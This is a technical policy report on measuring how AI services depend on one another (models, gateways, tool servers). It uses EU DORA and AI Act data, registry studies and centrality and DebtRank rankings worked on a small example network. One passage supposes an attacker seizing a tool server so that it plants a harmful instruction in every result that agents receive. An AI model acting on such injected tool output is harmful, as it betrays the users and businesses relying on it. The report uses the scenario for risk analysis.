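
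The four-step scales are also too coarse for calculating a weight. Suppose an insurer reports "material reliance" on a model and "medium complexity" in replacing it. Material reliance might mean that 30% to 80% of the work stops, and medium complexity that a replacement could take over 20% to 60% of the stopped work. If switching takes four hours, the weight for a 24-hour outage could range from 0.15 to 0.67. The switching time would also have to come from another source, since the register records how fast the insurer wants to recover, not how fast it can switch.

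The data vary in quality. In a 2024 trial with almost 1,000 financial entities, only 6.5% of the registers analysed passed all 116 checks (ESMA, 2024). Half of the rest failed fewer than five, so many of the errors may have been easy to fix. Such checks are better at catching missing identifiers than at catching an insurer's mistakes about what it relies on.

The registers also go out of date. Banco de España's *Supervision of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* dates the collection of the first registers to April and May 2025, about six months before the agencies announced their designations. That delay makes little difference for a bank's main cloud contract, but many customers could stop using a model version within six months.

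### What the AI Act's documentation adds

Under the AI Act, information mostly flows from a model's developer to the companies that build on it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what those companies must receive, including the model's intended tasks, its licence, the format of its inputs and outputs, and the software needed to use it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for this documentation. A provider that has modified or fine-tuned someone else's general-purpose model must name the original and its version under "model dependencies". Another field lists distribution channels, such as a company's own service or an open-source repository. Signatories keep each version of the document for ten years after the model's release, which would help an investigator reconstruct which providers had built on which models.

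The form has no field for customers, so a regulator can learn from it that Model S began as a modified copy of Model L, but not that a hospital uses Model S. The AI Office also has to ask for the document, stating its legal basis and purpose. It may request only the items it strictly needs, and mapping a whole market may not count as such a need.

Some of the information is public. In its template for the public summary of training data, the European Commission (2025) also asks for the name of any general-purpose model that the provider modified. Under another of the Act's annexes, reproduced in Springlex's *Annex 11*, providers of models with systemic risk must, where applicable, describe how software components build on or feed into one another. These descriptions might reveal a few of the provider's suppliers. But the European Union has simplified documentation for smaller companies in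 its Digital Omnibus, so legislators seem to want less of this paperwork from them.

### Public maps, component lists and logs

Researchers were mapping AI dependencies before these duties applied. Ecosystem Graphs, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published in 2023, linked datasets, models and applications known to build on one another. It is now mainly of historical interest, since a map that people maintain by hand can't keep up with the number of new models. Later researchers have traced family trees of models on Hugging Face, where developers can name the model they started from. These trees are useful for tracing inherited flaws but of little use for studying outages, since downloaded copies keep working if the original goes offline.

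Cen and colleagues collect links between companies from news articles, research papers and company filings, often using a language model to sort the material. Users can click on a link to see the evidence for it. The researchers deliberately use only public sources, to find out what outsiders cannot learn. They found that companies disclose different things in different places, so a press release may describe a relationship differently from a filing with the US financial regulator.

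A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program, with their versions. A version for AI can also list a model's publisher, its host and the libraries it needs. Such lists would have helped people find out whether another package had installed the malicious version of LiteLLM on their computers. But a bill of materials may omit a remote service that the program calls, and it doesn't normally record how much work would stop if a component failed.

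Public usage data from gateways such as OpenRouter shows how much traffic each model gets this week but doesn't identify the customers. A gateway's private logs are more valuable. If a model goes down at 10:00 and a customer's requests reappear on another model at 10:07, the log shows that switching took seven minutes, which is better evidence than the customer's own estimate.

Model providers have similar logs, which record the account, model version and time of every request. A provider can't tell from these logs whether a request came from an ambulance dispatcher or a holiday-planning app unless it also reads the content, which raises privacy problems. A reseller also appears in the logs as one large customer.

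### Measuring tool servers from the outside

Researchers have used public registries to collect data on tool servers. Guo and colleagues took about 17,000 listings from six registries in the summer of 2025, but more than half were placeholders, inactive copies or otherwise unusable. On one registry, MCP Market, only 26% of the servers were valid. The 8,401 valid projects across all six were 8,060 tool servers and 341 clients, which are programs that connect to the servers. A regulator that counted listings would therefore greatly overestimate how many alternatives a customer has.

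The filtering was also imperfect. In a manual check of 500 entries, it was 93.5% accurate at spotting invalid servers. About 22% of the servers that passed had not been updated for over a year, although the filter was supposed to exclude projects abandoned for that long. Many servers also appear on several registries. Guo and colleagues give the share as 41.9% in one place and 32.3% in another, and on either figure an analyst who added up the registries' totals would count thousands of servers twice.

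*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) looked at where remote tool servers connect to the internet. The sample included all 29 remote servers in the official MCP registry and 150 from Smithery, a commercial registry that also hosts servers. The 150 were those ranked 1 to 50, 201 to 250, and 1,001 to 1,050 by use. Of the 179 addresses, 76 accepted a connection within five seconds, 20 from the official registry and 56 from Smithery.

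Sohail found 65 of the 76 on the network of one company, Cloudflare. Three other networks had three servers each, and two had one each. To measure this concentration, Sohail used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to assess markets. It is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = (65 ÷ 76)² + 3 × (3 ÷ 76)² + 2 × (1 ÷ 76)² = 0.736

The index is 1 if one network hosts every server and 0.25 if four networks host a quarter each. It equals the chance that two servers picked at random, with replacement, are on the same network. Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated, so 0.736 looks alarming.

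But all 56 Smithery servers share a single web domain that Smithery runs. They are closer to one decision by Smithery than to 56 decisions by independent developers. Sohail points out that the share on Smithery's platform partly reflects how many servers came from each registry, but gives the index only for the whole sample. If all 56 are on Cloudflare's network, as the shared domain suggests, the other 20 consist of nine on Cloudflare, three each on three networks, and one each on two:

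HHI = (9² + 3 × 3² + 2 × 1²) ÷ 20² = 110 ÷ 400 = 0.275

That is barely above Sohail's threshold. If one of the nine had been on a network with only one server, the index would have been 0.24.

Leaving Smithery out isn't obviously right either, because it is a large part of the market. The ranks Sohail sampled imply that it lists at least 1,050 servers. If 37% of those were reachable, as in the sample, and all of them used Cloudflare, combining them with the other 20 servers would give an index of about 0.95. The index depends heavily on how much weight Smithery gets, so 0.736 mostly describes the sample. A failure at Cloudflare would probably cut off many public tool servers, and a failure at Smithery would probably cut off everything on its platform.

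The index has other limits as a measure of dependence. It counts a server that nobody uses the same as one that thousands of agents need. An address on Cloudflare's network shows where a call arrives, but Cloudflare also relays traffic to machines that other companies host, and an outsider may not be able to see who those hosts are. According to Sohail, the data are from June 2025, which is a long time ago in this field.

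Requiring a login is good security practice, but it often prevents outside researchers from finding out what a server does. Of the 76 servers, 63 required a login before they would list their tools, and only seven gave the list to anyone who asked. Neither study records which businesses depend on which servers, so neither can supply the links between them that a ranking needs.

### Why the hidden edges matter most

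The dependencies missing from public data are often the important ones. A hospital that connects an agent to patient records will probably use a private tool server, which it would be unlikely to list in a public registry. Sohail had to exclude private, corporate and invitation-only registries because outsiders can't find them. A map made from public listings therefore contains too many experiments and too few services that people rely on.

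When a model is resold, even its supplier may not know who depends on it. In the example network, L's provider has two customers in its records, the gateway G and the shopping assistant A. The language tutor B and the insurance service C also depend on L, but they buy from G, so L's provider may never have heard of them. B and C may not know that they depend on L either, since G can change models without telling them. An analyst who doesn't know that G uses L would leave out that edge, and this can change a ranking.

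Further up the chain, confidentiality clauses often conceal a supplier's suppliers, and many customers know little about the AI they buy.

Agents add dependencies that may not exist until the moment of use. Guo and colleagues describe how an application gathers the tools from all its connected servers into one list, from which the model picks a tool for each request. A server can also announce new or changed tools while the agent is running. A contract or list of components may therefore not mention the tool the agent ends up using. Guo and colleagues relied mainly on the dependencies that developers declare and acknowledge that this can miss what a program does when it runs.

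Logs can supply some of the missing data. Suppose an agent looked up 1,000 addresses last month, 700 on the tool server T and 300 on a competitor. The share of lookups that use T is 0.7, but the weight could be far lower, because the agent might switch to the competitor by itself within seconds if T failed. It might instead choose an unfamiliar server that returns wrong addresses. The operator can block T in a test to see what the agent does.

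### Ways to fill the gaps

Mandatory registers like DORA's produce the most complete records, because the customer knows what a service is for and what would happen without it. They also require work from the most companies. If 10,000 businesses each had five AI suppliers, they would have to complete and update 50,000 records.

Far fewer companies would have to report if the regulator collected the data from suppliers. Each supplier would report only its direct customers, and the regulator would combine the reports. L's provider would report G and A, and G would report B and C, so the regulator could see the whole chain even though neither company can. The monthly user reports that Röttger and colleagues proposed for measuring reach could be a starting point, but they would need to name business customers and cover gateways and tool servers as well as models. Suppliers still couldn't report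 how much of a customer's work would stop if the service stopped.

The most practical approach is probably to collect data from both suppliers and customers. Suppliers would report who their customers are. The regulator would then ask only customers in areas such as health, payments and energy which functions depend on each supplier, what share of the work it handles, and what fallbacks they have. Those answers could also identify suppliers too small to report.

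Sampling takes less work than questioning every business but is worse at finding rare dependencies. Suppose a regulator questions 500 businesses chosen at random from 10,000. If 400 of the 10,000 rely on the address checker, the sample will include about 20 of them, and the estimate for all 10,000 will usually fall between 230 and 570. If 60 payment companies rely on a small firm's model, the sample will include about three of them, and there is roughly a 5% chance it will include none. The regulator can reduce this problem by questioning every payment company and sampling only the less critical sectors. Sampling by popularity, as Sohail did with Smithery's servers, wouldn't help much, because an essential service can have few users.

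Statistical reconstruction estimates missing edges from totals that are easier to obtain. The simplest method assumes that every customer divides its spending among suppliers in the same proportions as the whole market:

estimated sale = supplier's total sales × customer's total spending ÷ total market

Suppose a bank and an insurer each spend €50 million on AI services, and supplier X receives €80 million of the total and supplier Y €20 million. The method estimates that each customer buys €40 million from X and €10 million from Y. The bank might actually buy everything from X, while the insurer buys €30 million from X and €20 million from Y. The totals would be the same, but the estimate would wrongly show the bank as having a second supplier.

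That error is serious because the regulator is looking for exclusive dependence. More elaborate methods generate many possible networks that fit the totals, which at least shows how uncertain the edges are. Spending is a weak guide to dependence in any case. A regulator can reasonably use reconstructed edges to decide whom to question next, but they are poor evidence for imposing duties on a named company.

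Companies that refuse to disclose their dependencies might still agree to a calculation that keeps their data hidden. In secret sharing, each company splits its figure into random pieces that add up to the original and gives one piece to each participant. Each participant then reports only the sum of the pieces it holds, and these sums add up to the total for all the companies. If three insurers would lose €4 million, €7 million and €2 million in an outage at the same developer, they could calculate their combined loss of €13 million without disclosing their individual figures.

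| Insurer's loss | Piece for insurer 1 | Piece for insurer 2 | Piece for insurer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €4 million | 10 | −9 | 3 |
| €7 million | −2 | 5 | 4 |
| €2 million | 6 | 1 | −5 |
| Sum of pieces | 14 | −3 | 2 |

Each insurer adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that sum. The three sums add up to 13, so the total loss is €13 million. No insurer has shown another its own figure. Real systems choose the pieces from a huge range of numbers, so that nobody can learn anything about an insurer's figure from a single piece.

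Adding up losses this way is easy, but following a failure through several layers of suppliers takes many more steps, including multiplications, which are slower and more complicated on hidden numbers. The method also can't discover a dependency that no participant knows about, or stop a participant from entering a false figure. Using it for designation is awkward because the regulator has to give reasons, which the supplier can challenge, and nobody can inspect the underlying data. A simpler option is for a statistical office to hold the pooled records and release only totals. Companies would have to trust the office, but its staff could look for mistakes.

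### Cost, trade secrets and the danger of a map

Experience with DORA suggests that collecting this data is a burden, but that some of the burden is avoidable. AFME, a trade association for banks and other financial firms, reports in *DORA Register of Information* (2025) that national authorities wanted different file formats and applied the same rules differently. Some rejected a file at the first error without checking the rest. Suppliers were also slow to obtain the identifiers that the register requires, because they are not generally required to have them. AFME has an interest in lighter rules, but most of its complaints are about poor coordination. It suggests a single European template and a place to test files before submission, both of which a new register for AI could have from the start.

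The benefit is harder to quantify. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) reports that nearly one-third of the major incidents in the European agencies' first annual review under DORA stemmed from dependence on third parties. This suggests that supplier failures are common enough to justify some paperwork, though it doesn't show that better records would have prevented any of the incidents.

Trade secrecy is a reasonable concern, since competitors could use a list of customers to decide whom to approach, but it is a better reason to restrict access to the data than to collect none. Contracts that forbid a company to name its suppliers usually allow disclosures required by law. The AI Act requires authorities that receive a model's documentation to keep it confidential and protect it against cyberattacks, and the same rule could apply to a dependency register.

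The map could also help an attacker, because it would show which services would do the most damage if they failed and which customers have no fallback. Guo and colleagues published overall patterns instead of detailed routes of attack for this kind of reason. ESMA and the other European agencies already publish the names of the critical suppliers they designate, which probably tells attackers little, since it is well known that banks use Amazon and Microsoft. But an attacker might never notice the three-person address checker without a record showing that 400 businesses depend on it. The regulator should therefore keep individual dependencies, fallbacks and switching times secret, even if it publishes the names of the suppliers it designates. It could also store the companies' names separately from the rest of the records, so that someone who stole one file would not have the whole map.

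## Ranking by position in the network: centrality measures

A regulator with a map of dependencies can score each supplier by its position in the network. Network researchers have invented hundreds of these scores, called centrality measures. Six cover the main ideas, and on the example network, three different suppliers rank first depending on which of the six the regulator uses.

In that network, the large model L supplies the gateway G and the shopping assistant A, while the small model S supplies only G. G supplies the language tutor B and the insurance service C. The address tool T supplies A, C and the ambulance dispatcher D.

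### Counting dependents, near and far

The simplest centrality measure is degree, here the number of direct dependents. T has three, L and G have two each, and S has one. A regulator can calculate degree from customer lists alone. But degree treats D, which stops completely without T, the same as A, which loses a fifth of its work.

Strength deals with this by adding up the weights of a supplier's links. G scores 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, T scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.7, L scores 0.8 and S scores 0.6. To calculate strength, the regulator needs the weights, which are much harder to get than customer lists. Both degree and strength count only direct customers, so B and C add nothing to L's score even though they depend on L through G.

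A supplier's reach is the total value of the applications that depend on it, directly or indirectly. The analyst finds them by following the arrows from the supplier as far as they go, and counts each one once. A, B, C and D account for 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 of total revenue. L reaches A directly and B and C through G, so it scores 0.9. T scores 0.7, and S and G score 0.5 each. Calculating reach requires a map of the whole chain and a value for each application, but no weights.

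A model's reach, meaning the number of models built on it directly or indirectly, can reveal importance that its own popularity does not. According to *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025), 98,436 of 109,211 models on Hugging Face, or about 90%, descend from 161 base models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that half of the models that others had built on had fewer downloads than their descendants combined. These links matter more for inherited flaws than for outages.

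In a dense network, however, almost every organization can reach almost all the others. The fifteen companies with the most links in the map by Cen and colleagues have between 206 and 1,345 links each. The number of organizations within two steps downstream of them varies much less, from 1,090 to 1,817.

Katz centrality is a compromise between degree and reach. It counts every route downstream but gives longer routes less credit:

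Katz score = a × (routes of one step) + a² × (routes of two steps) + a³ × (routes of three steps) + …

If *a* is one half, a direct dependent counts for 1/2 and a dependent two steps away for 1/4. L has two routes of each length, so it scores 2 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.5. T has three one-step routes and also scores 1.5. G scores 2 × 1/2 = 1.0, and S scores 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = 1.0.

The tie between L and T depends on the value of *a*. At 0.4, T leads by 1.2 to 1.12, and at 0.6, L leads by 1.92 to 1.8. Nothing on the map determines the right value, so a regulator that designated L because it had picked 0.6 would have trouble defending the decision. If the network contains loops, *a* also has to be small enough to keep the total from growing without limit.

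An analyst can include the weights by multiplying them along each route. With *a* still at one half, G and T then score 0.85, S scores 0.56 and L scores 0.53. L drops from joint first to last, mainly because G would lose only 0.3 of its work without L.

### Betweenness

Betweenness measures how often a node lies on the way from one node to another. For every pair of other nodes, the analyst finds the shortest routes between them and works out what share pass through the node in question:

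betweenness of v = sum, over all pairs s and t, of (shortest routes from s to t through v ÷ all shortest routes from s to t)

Researchers first used betweenness centrality on networks whose links have no direction, and White and Borgatti (1994) extended it to directed networks. It requires a complete map of the links but no weights or values. In the example network, G scores 4 because it lies on the only route from L to B, L to C, S to B and S to C.

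Every other node scores 0, including T, which the ambulance dispatcher can't work without. T scores 0 because it starts every route it is on, so no route passes through it. A regulator using betweenness alone would never designate a supplier that has no suppliers of its own on the map.

If a second gateway had the same links as G, each of the four pairs would have two equally short routes, and G's score would fall to 2. The lower score makes sense if customers can use either gateway, but not if they need both.

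The usual formula for betweenness centrality implicitly assumes that things travel only by the shortest routes. In *A measure of betweenness centrality based on random walks*, Newman objects to this assumption and proposes a measure that takes nearly all routes into account. The difference could matter for an orchestrator that retries failed calls through other services.

Betweenness can pick out nodes that a count of customers would miss. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) divides each software package's betweenness by its number of links to find poorly connected packages that act as bridges. One Python package had only two links but a betweenness of 85,891, for a ratio of about 42,945. The package is worth a closer look but may not be important, because betweenness gives a pair of abandoned packages the same weight as a pair that hospitals use.

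### PageRank, and how to run it backwards

Google developed PageRank to rank web pages. Applied to suppliers, it gives a high score to those with many dependents, especially if the dependents have high scores themselves:

PR(v) = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × sum of PR(u) ÷ k(u), over every service u that depends directly on v

*N* is the number of nodes, and *k(u)* is the number of direct suppliers that service *u* has. The damping factor *d* is usually 0.85, so each service passes on 85% of its score, split equally among its suppliers. To calculate the scores, a regulator needs to know only which services supply which.

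The four applications have no dependents, so each receives only the basic score, set here to 1. T receives D's whole contribution and half of A's and C's, so it scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 2.7. G scores 1 + 0.85 × (1 + 0.5) = 2.3. L receives half of A's contribution and half of G's larger one, so it scores 2.4. S receives the other half of G's and scores 2.0.

The direction of the edges is easy to get wrong. A web link points to the page whose score it should raise, but a dependency edge points away from the supplier whose score it should raise. An analyst who forgets to reverse the edges gives services higher scores for having suppliers. On the example network, G would rise from third place to first with a score of 2.28, the insurance service C would be second with 2.25, and T would fall from first place to a tie for last with L and S at 1.0.

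*Towards Using Package Centrality Trend to Identify Packages in Decline* (2021) applied PageRank to npm, a large repository of JavaScript packages. Its links ran in the right direction, from each package to the packages it depends on, so a package's score rose with the number and scores of its dependents. Because PageRank scores shrink as a network grows, the study compared packages by rank rather than by score. If a law set a fixed PageRank cut-off, suppliers could fall below it just because other companies had joined the network.

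Cen and colleagues found that different AI companies led on different measures. Google had the most links and the highest betweenness, NVIDIA reached the most organizations within two steps, and OpenAI had the highest PageRank. The arrows in their network run from supplier to user, so unless these were reversed for PageRank, OpenAI's first place reflects what it receives from others. NVIDIA's scores suggest that they may not have been reversed. When the researchers kept only links in which one organization supplies another, NVIDIA ranked third of the fifteen listed companies by reach but eighth by PageRank, as one would expect of a chip designer with few suppliers on the map.

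Cen and colleagues also used SpringRank, which estimates how far upstream an organization is and can handle loops. The chip manufacturer TSMC ranked first on this measure, although it is not among the fifteen companies with the most links. The search for documents started from 36 model developers, including all fifteen of those companies, so their high link counts partly reflect where the researchers looked.

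PageRank also splits a customer's contribution among its suppliers, even when the customer cannot operate without one of them, and changing the direction of the links does not fix this weakness. If the ambulance dispatcher D started buying maps from a new supplier, D would still stop completely without T, but it would pass only half of its contribution to T. T's score would fall from 2.7 to 2.3, and L would take first place.

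### The six rankings beside the compute test

| Measure | Question it answers | Data it needs | L | S | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Did training take more than 10^25 operations? | The provider's estimate | Yes | No | No figure | No figure |
| Degree | How many services use the supplier directly? | Customer lists | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Strength | How much work would direct customers lose, in whole services? | Customer lists and weights | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
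| Reach | What share of total value is anywhere downstream? | All links and application values | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Katz, with *a* at one half | How many routes lead downstream, if longer ones count less? | All links | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| PageRank, in units of the basic score | Do well-connected services depend on the supplier? | All links | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Betweenness | How many pairs of nodes does the supplier connect? | All links | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

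The compute test selects L, which clearly leads only on reach. T ranks first or joint first on four of the six centrality measures, although it has no training compute.

### PageRank and betweenness on Maven Central

The two measures' results differ even more on a large software network. *Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) examines the main public repository of Java libraries. The full records, from August 2024, contain about 15 million nodes, each a library or one published release of it. The researchers selected the 5,000 libraries with the most incoming dependency links and followed the connections two steps outward, which gave them 1,397,519 nodes and 20,934,596 links.

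The ten nodes with the highest PageRank belong to three libraries. An annotations library from the Apache Felix project has the first six places, one for the library and five for individual releases. The testing framework JUnit is seventh, and three releases of Hamcrest, another testing tool, are eighth to tenth.

None of these is in the top ten for betweenness. The top three, in order, are micrometer-core, which monitors application performance; spring-core, part of a popular framework for building applications; and reactor-core, which helps programs do several things at once. The top ten also includes a database driver and the logging library log4j-core.

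Ogenrwot and colleagues interpret the PageRank leaders as foundations and the betweenness leaders as bridges, and they consider both a systemic risk. The PageRank list is not very convincing as a guide to outage risk. Developers use JUnit and Hamcrest to test programs before release, so if both disappeared, software already running would keep working. One Felix library also takes six places because versions and products are ranked together.

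The direction of the dependency links is not entirely clear from the description of the network. JUnit's high PageRank suggests that they correctly point from each project to the software it depends on, since a great many Java projects use JUnit.

The sample is a bigger problem for anyone looking for obscure but essential suppliers. Even the ten least-used libraries that the researchers list had more than 2,700 incoming links each. A Java equivalent of the three-person address checker, with its 400 customers, would have had little chance of standing out. Reach would not help much in this network either, because 208,270 of its nodes can all reach one another and would have the same score.

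### Choosing the measure to fit the failure

The six rankings disagree because each measure suits a different way for failures to spread. Borgatti (2005), in *Centrality and network flow*, classifies flows by the routes they take and by how they spread. A parcel leaves one place when it moves to the next, for example, whereas a rumour stays with everyone who has heard it. Borgatti uses simulations to show that the standard formulas give wrong answers for flows they were not designed for, and notes that the most common measures don't suit most of the flows that interest researchers. The regulator therefore has to decide which kind of failure it is worried about and choose a measure that suits it, since averaging the six rankings would not produce a better one.

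Reach is the best measure for a compromised tool. If an attacker takes over T and adds a harmful instruction to every address it returns, the instruction goes to A, C and D at once and is just as harmful in each. A's low weight of 0.2 does not protect it, because one poisoned answer may be enough. Compromises can also pass through intermediaries. Ogenrwot and colleagues recall the 2021 flaw in the logging library log4j, which affected many projects that had not chosen log4j but relied on other libraries that used it. Reach gives the worst case, since some services will filter out the instruction or not call the tool that day.

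Betweenness fits a routing bottleneck, where calls have to pass through a particular node and usually take a direct route. It correctly identifies G, but it weights every pair of nodes equally, whether they exchange ten calls a day or ten million. A regulator with access to gateway logs could count the actual calls instead.

PageRank fits none of these failures well because it divides a customer's weight among its suppliers, and the effects of a failure aren't divided that way. It is more useful for deciding whom to question first when the regulator has little more than a list of links.

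For an outage, strength is the best of the six measures as long as the damage stops at direct customers. If the damage travels further, weighted Katz fits better, but the analyst should set *a* to 1 if the network has no loops, because the weights already shrink the effect at each step and a further discount would count the same weakening twice. Even then, an hour of the language tutor's work counts as much as an hour of ambulance dispatch. A ranking for outages has to combine the weights with the value of each application and cap C's loss at 100% of its work.

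## Ranking by the loss a failure would cause: DebtRank adapted to AI services

Researchers developed DebtRank for banks after the 2008 crisis. It combines weights and values in the way a ranking for outages needs. An analyst follows the distress from one failed institution through the network, caps every other institution's loss at 100%, and adds up the value lost. A score of 0.3 means the rest of the network would lose 30% of its total value.

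### How DebtRank works for banks

Battiston, Puliga and colleagues (2012), in *DebtRank*, compare what one bank has lent to another with the lender's capital, the cushion that absorbs its losses:

impact of borrower on lender = loan ÷ lender's capital, up to a maximum of 1

If a bank with €10 million of capital has lent €4 million to a bank that fails, the failed bank's impact on the lender is 4/10 = 0.4. The lender's distress, measured from 0 (unharmed) to 1 (in default), rises to 0.4. The lender is now a weaker borrower, so if its impact on a third bank is 0.5, that bank's distress rises by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In earlier models of default cascades, a bank passed on no distress until it defaulted.

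Each bank passes on distress only once, in the step after it is first hit. Otherwise, two banks that had lent to each other would pass the same loss back and forth, and the analyst would count it many times. At the end, the analyst multiplies each bank's distress by its share of the network's value and adds up the results. The analyst then subtracts the initial distress so that the score covers only the damage to other banks.

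Battiston and colleagues tried this on the 22 institutions that borrowed the most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency loans of 2008 to 2010, which peaked at about $1.2 trillion. The loans among these institutions were confidential, so the researchers estimated the dependencies from the shares the institutions owned in one another. They also assumed that no single default would initially cost a bank more than a fifth of its capital.

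The average DebtRank of the 22 institutions rose from 0.08 early in the crisis to 0.52 at the peak. By then, many of them could individually affect more than 70% of the network's value, although each held less than 10% of the assets. The correlation between size and DebtRank was always below 0.4. Battiston and colleagues concluded that regulators should worry about banks that are "too central to fail" as well as those that are too big, but advised caution because the network was only a proxy for the real one.

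The shareholdings and asset sizes in this calculation stayed the same. The scores rose because the banks' market value fell, leaving them less able to absorb losses. An AI supplier could likewise become more important without gaining customers if its existing customers let their fallbacks lapse.

### From capital to capacity

For AI services, the analyst replaces capital with the capacity to do work. The dependency weight, which already allows for any fallback, takes the place of the loan divided by capital. The rule for updating each service is:

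h_j(t) = min(1, h_j(t−1) + sum of W_ij × h_i(t−1)), over every supplier i that was first hit at step t−1

Here *h_j(t)* is the share of service *j*'s capacity lost by step *t*, and *W_ij* is the weight of the edge from supplier *i* to service *j*. A step is one link along the chain, not a unit of time. The score is the sum of each service's final loss multiplied by its value, minus the same sum for the initial losses.

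Suppose the large model L fails in the example network.

| Step | L | G | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0 |

In step 2, the shopping assistant A loses half its work and the gateway G loses 0.3. In step 3, G passes its loss on to the language tutor B, which loses 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and to the insurance service C, which loses 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Nothing depends on A, B or C, so the process stops there. The value lost is:

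0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.200 + 0.081 + 0.048 = 0.329

There is no initial shock to subtract, because the suppliers have no value of their own in this network. The same calculation for the other suppliers gives:

| Supplier that fails | A loses | B loses | C loses | D loses | Share of total value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway G | 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.430 |
| Large model L | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.329 |
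| Address tool T | 0.20 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.280 |
| Small model S | 0 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.258 |

The gateway ranks first, although it has no training compute. L, the only one of the four that exceeds the AI Act's threshold, ranks second. S scores about a fifth less than L, although its training took about a sixtieth as much compute.

The ranking depends on the values as much as on the weights. If the analyst used the points for public functions instead of revenue, T, which ambulance dispatch depends on, would rank first with 0.72.

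*DebtRank-transparency* (2013) also defines a normalised version, which divides each score by the sum of all the scores. A regulator would do better to use the original scores, because they show the share of value that would be lost in an outage at each supplier. The four scores here add up to 1.297, because one application's losses can count towards several suppliers. Normalising would therefore reduce G's score from 0.43 to 0.33, although the loss from an outage at G would still be 43% of the value.

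### A hidden edge, a fallback and a shared host

Now suppose that T uses the small model S to make sense of badly written addresses, with a weight of 0.9, and that its operator has told nobody. If S fails, G loses 0.6 and T loses 0.9. T's loss costs A 0.18 and the ambulance dispatcher D 0.9. C suffers through both G and T, and loses 0.48 + 0.45 = 0.93. B still loses 0.54. The total is:

0.4 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.510

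Adding the one missing edge moves S from last place to first. D needs no model of its own, but a model outage would now stop nine tenths of its work. The edge's exact weight isn't critical, since S overtakes G once the weight exceeds about 0.61.

If G instead arranged, in the original network, for L to take over most of the calls it sends to S, the weight from S to G would fall from 0.6 to 0.1, and B would lose 0.09 and C would lose 0.08 when S fails. S's score would drop from 0.258 to 0.043 without any change to the model or any action by its developer. A regulator could therefore sometimes improve safety more by persuading one gateway to prepare a fallback than by imposing duties on the model's developer.

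The third variant adds a hosting network H to the original eight nodes, and G and T depend on it completely. If H fails, G and T lose everything. A then loses 0.2, B loses 0.9 and D loses 1. C would lose 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, but the cap limits this to 1. H scores 0.08 + 0.27 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.65, more than any other supplier.

The separate scores of G and T add up to 0.71. This is 0.06 more than the score when both fail together, because the sum counts 0.3 of C's work twice, and C's value is 0.2. The same double counting happens when one company owns two services, so a regulator that wants a score for the company should simulate both services failing together instead of adding their separate scores.

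### Essential inputs and the Hungarian supply network

Adding C's losses from the failures of G and T makes sense if the failures affect different insurance claims. If the same claims need both services, the second failure does little further harm. Diem and colleagues deal with this in their version of DebtRank for factories. In it, a producer can make only as much as its scarcest essential input allows, so if it loses half of each of two essential inputs, its output falls by half rather than to zero. Losses from shortages of non-essential inputs are added together.

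This rule matters for C in the hidden-edge variant, where C loses 48% of its work through G and 45% through T. If the same claims need both services, C's total loss could be as low as 48%, and S would score 0.420, just behind G's 0.430. S ranks first only if C loses more than 53% of its work, so the regulator would have to ask the insurer which claims use which service.

Diem and colleagues built their network from Hungarian tax records for 2017, using pairs of firms with at least two recurring transactions. They followed failures from suppliers to customers, who lose inputs, and from customers to suppliers, who lose orders. The second direction matters less for an AI outage. If the shopping assistant closes, L's provider loses income, but L keeps running.

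They also reduced the effect of losing a supplier with a small market share, assuming that its customers could find another. They treated a supplier with more than half of its industry's sales as irreplaceable in the short term.

The risk was concentrated in very few firms. The 32 firms that could each disrupt about 23% of national output accounted for 45% of the sum of all firms' scores, and the top 100 accounted for 74%. Only 165 of the 91,595 firms scored above 1%, and the median firm's failure would affect less than 0.001% of output.

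About two thirds of those 32 firms depended critically on one another, so if any of them failed, the rest would stop. The others supplied this core. Some of these suppliers were small and would have scored low if they had sold to other customers. A tiny tool server could likewise become important by supplying one orchestrator that much else depends on.

These results depend heavily on which inputs count as essential. When Diem and colleagues treated every input as non-essential, the group of very dangerous firms disappeared. When they treated every input as essential, it grew to 66 firms that could each affect about 42% of output. Their main scenario treats purchased services as non-essential for every firm. Software and hosting are services, so the same settings would treat a language model as non-essential even to a company whose only product is an AI tutor. A regulator can use the method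 but would need different settings.

Only 20 of the 32 most dangerous firms in 2016 were still in the top group in 2017. Diem and colleagues describe their index as a way to rank firms, not as a precise forecast of lost output.

### Losses that arrive late, and losses that are not proportional

Because each node passes on distress only once, the score can miss some of the damage. Suppose that, in the hidden-edge variant, G also uses T, with a weight of 0.4. When S fails, G immediately loses 0.6 and passes that on. One step later, T's failure adds 0.36 to G's loss, but G has already passed on distress, so the second loss never reaches B and C, and S's score stays at 0.510.

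In *DebtRank*, Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015) change the rule so that a node passes on every new loss it suffers. B then loses 0.864 and C loses everything, which raises S's score to 0.621. The original score is never higher than the revised one, and the two are equal if only one path leads from the failed node to each of the others. Both rules also give the same result for every other DebtRank score reported so far for the example network, because none of its services receives a loss too late to pass it on.

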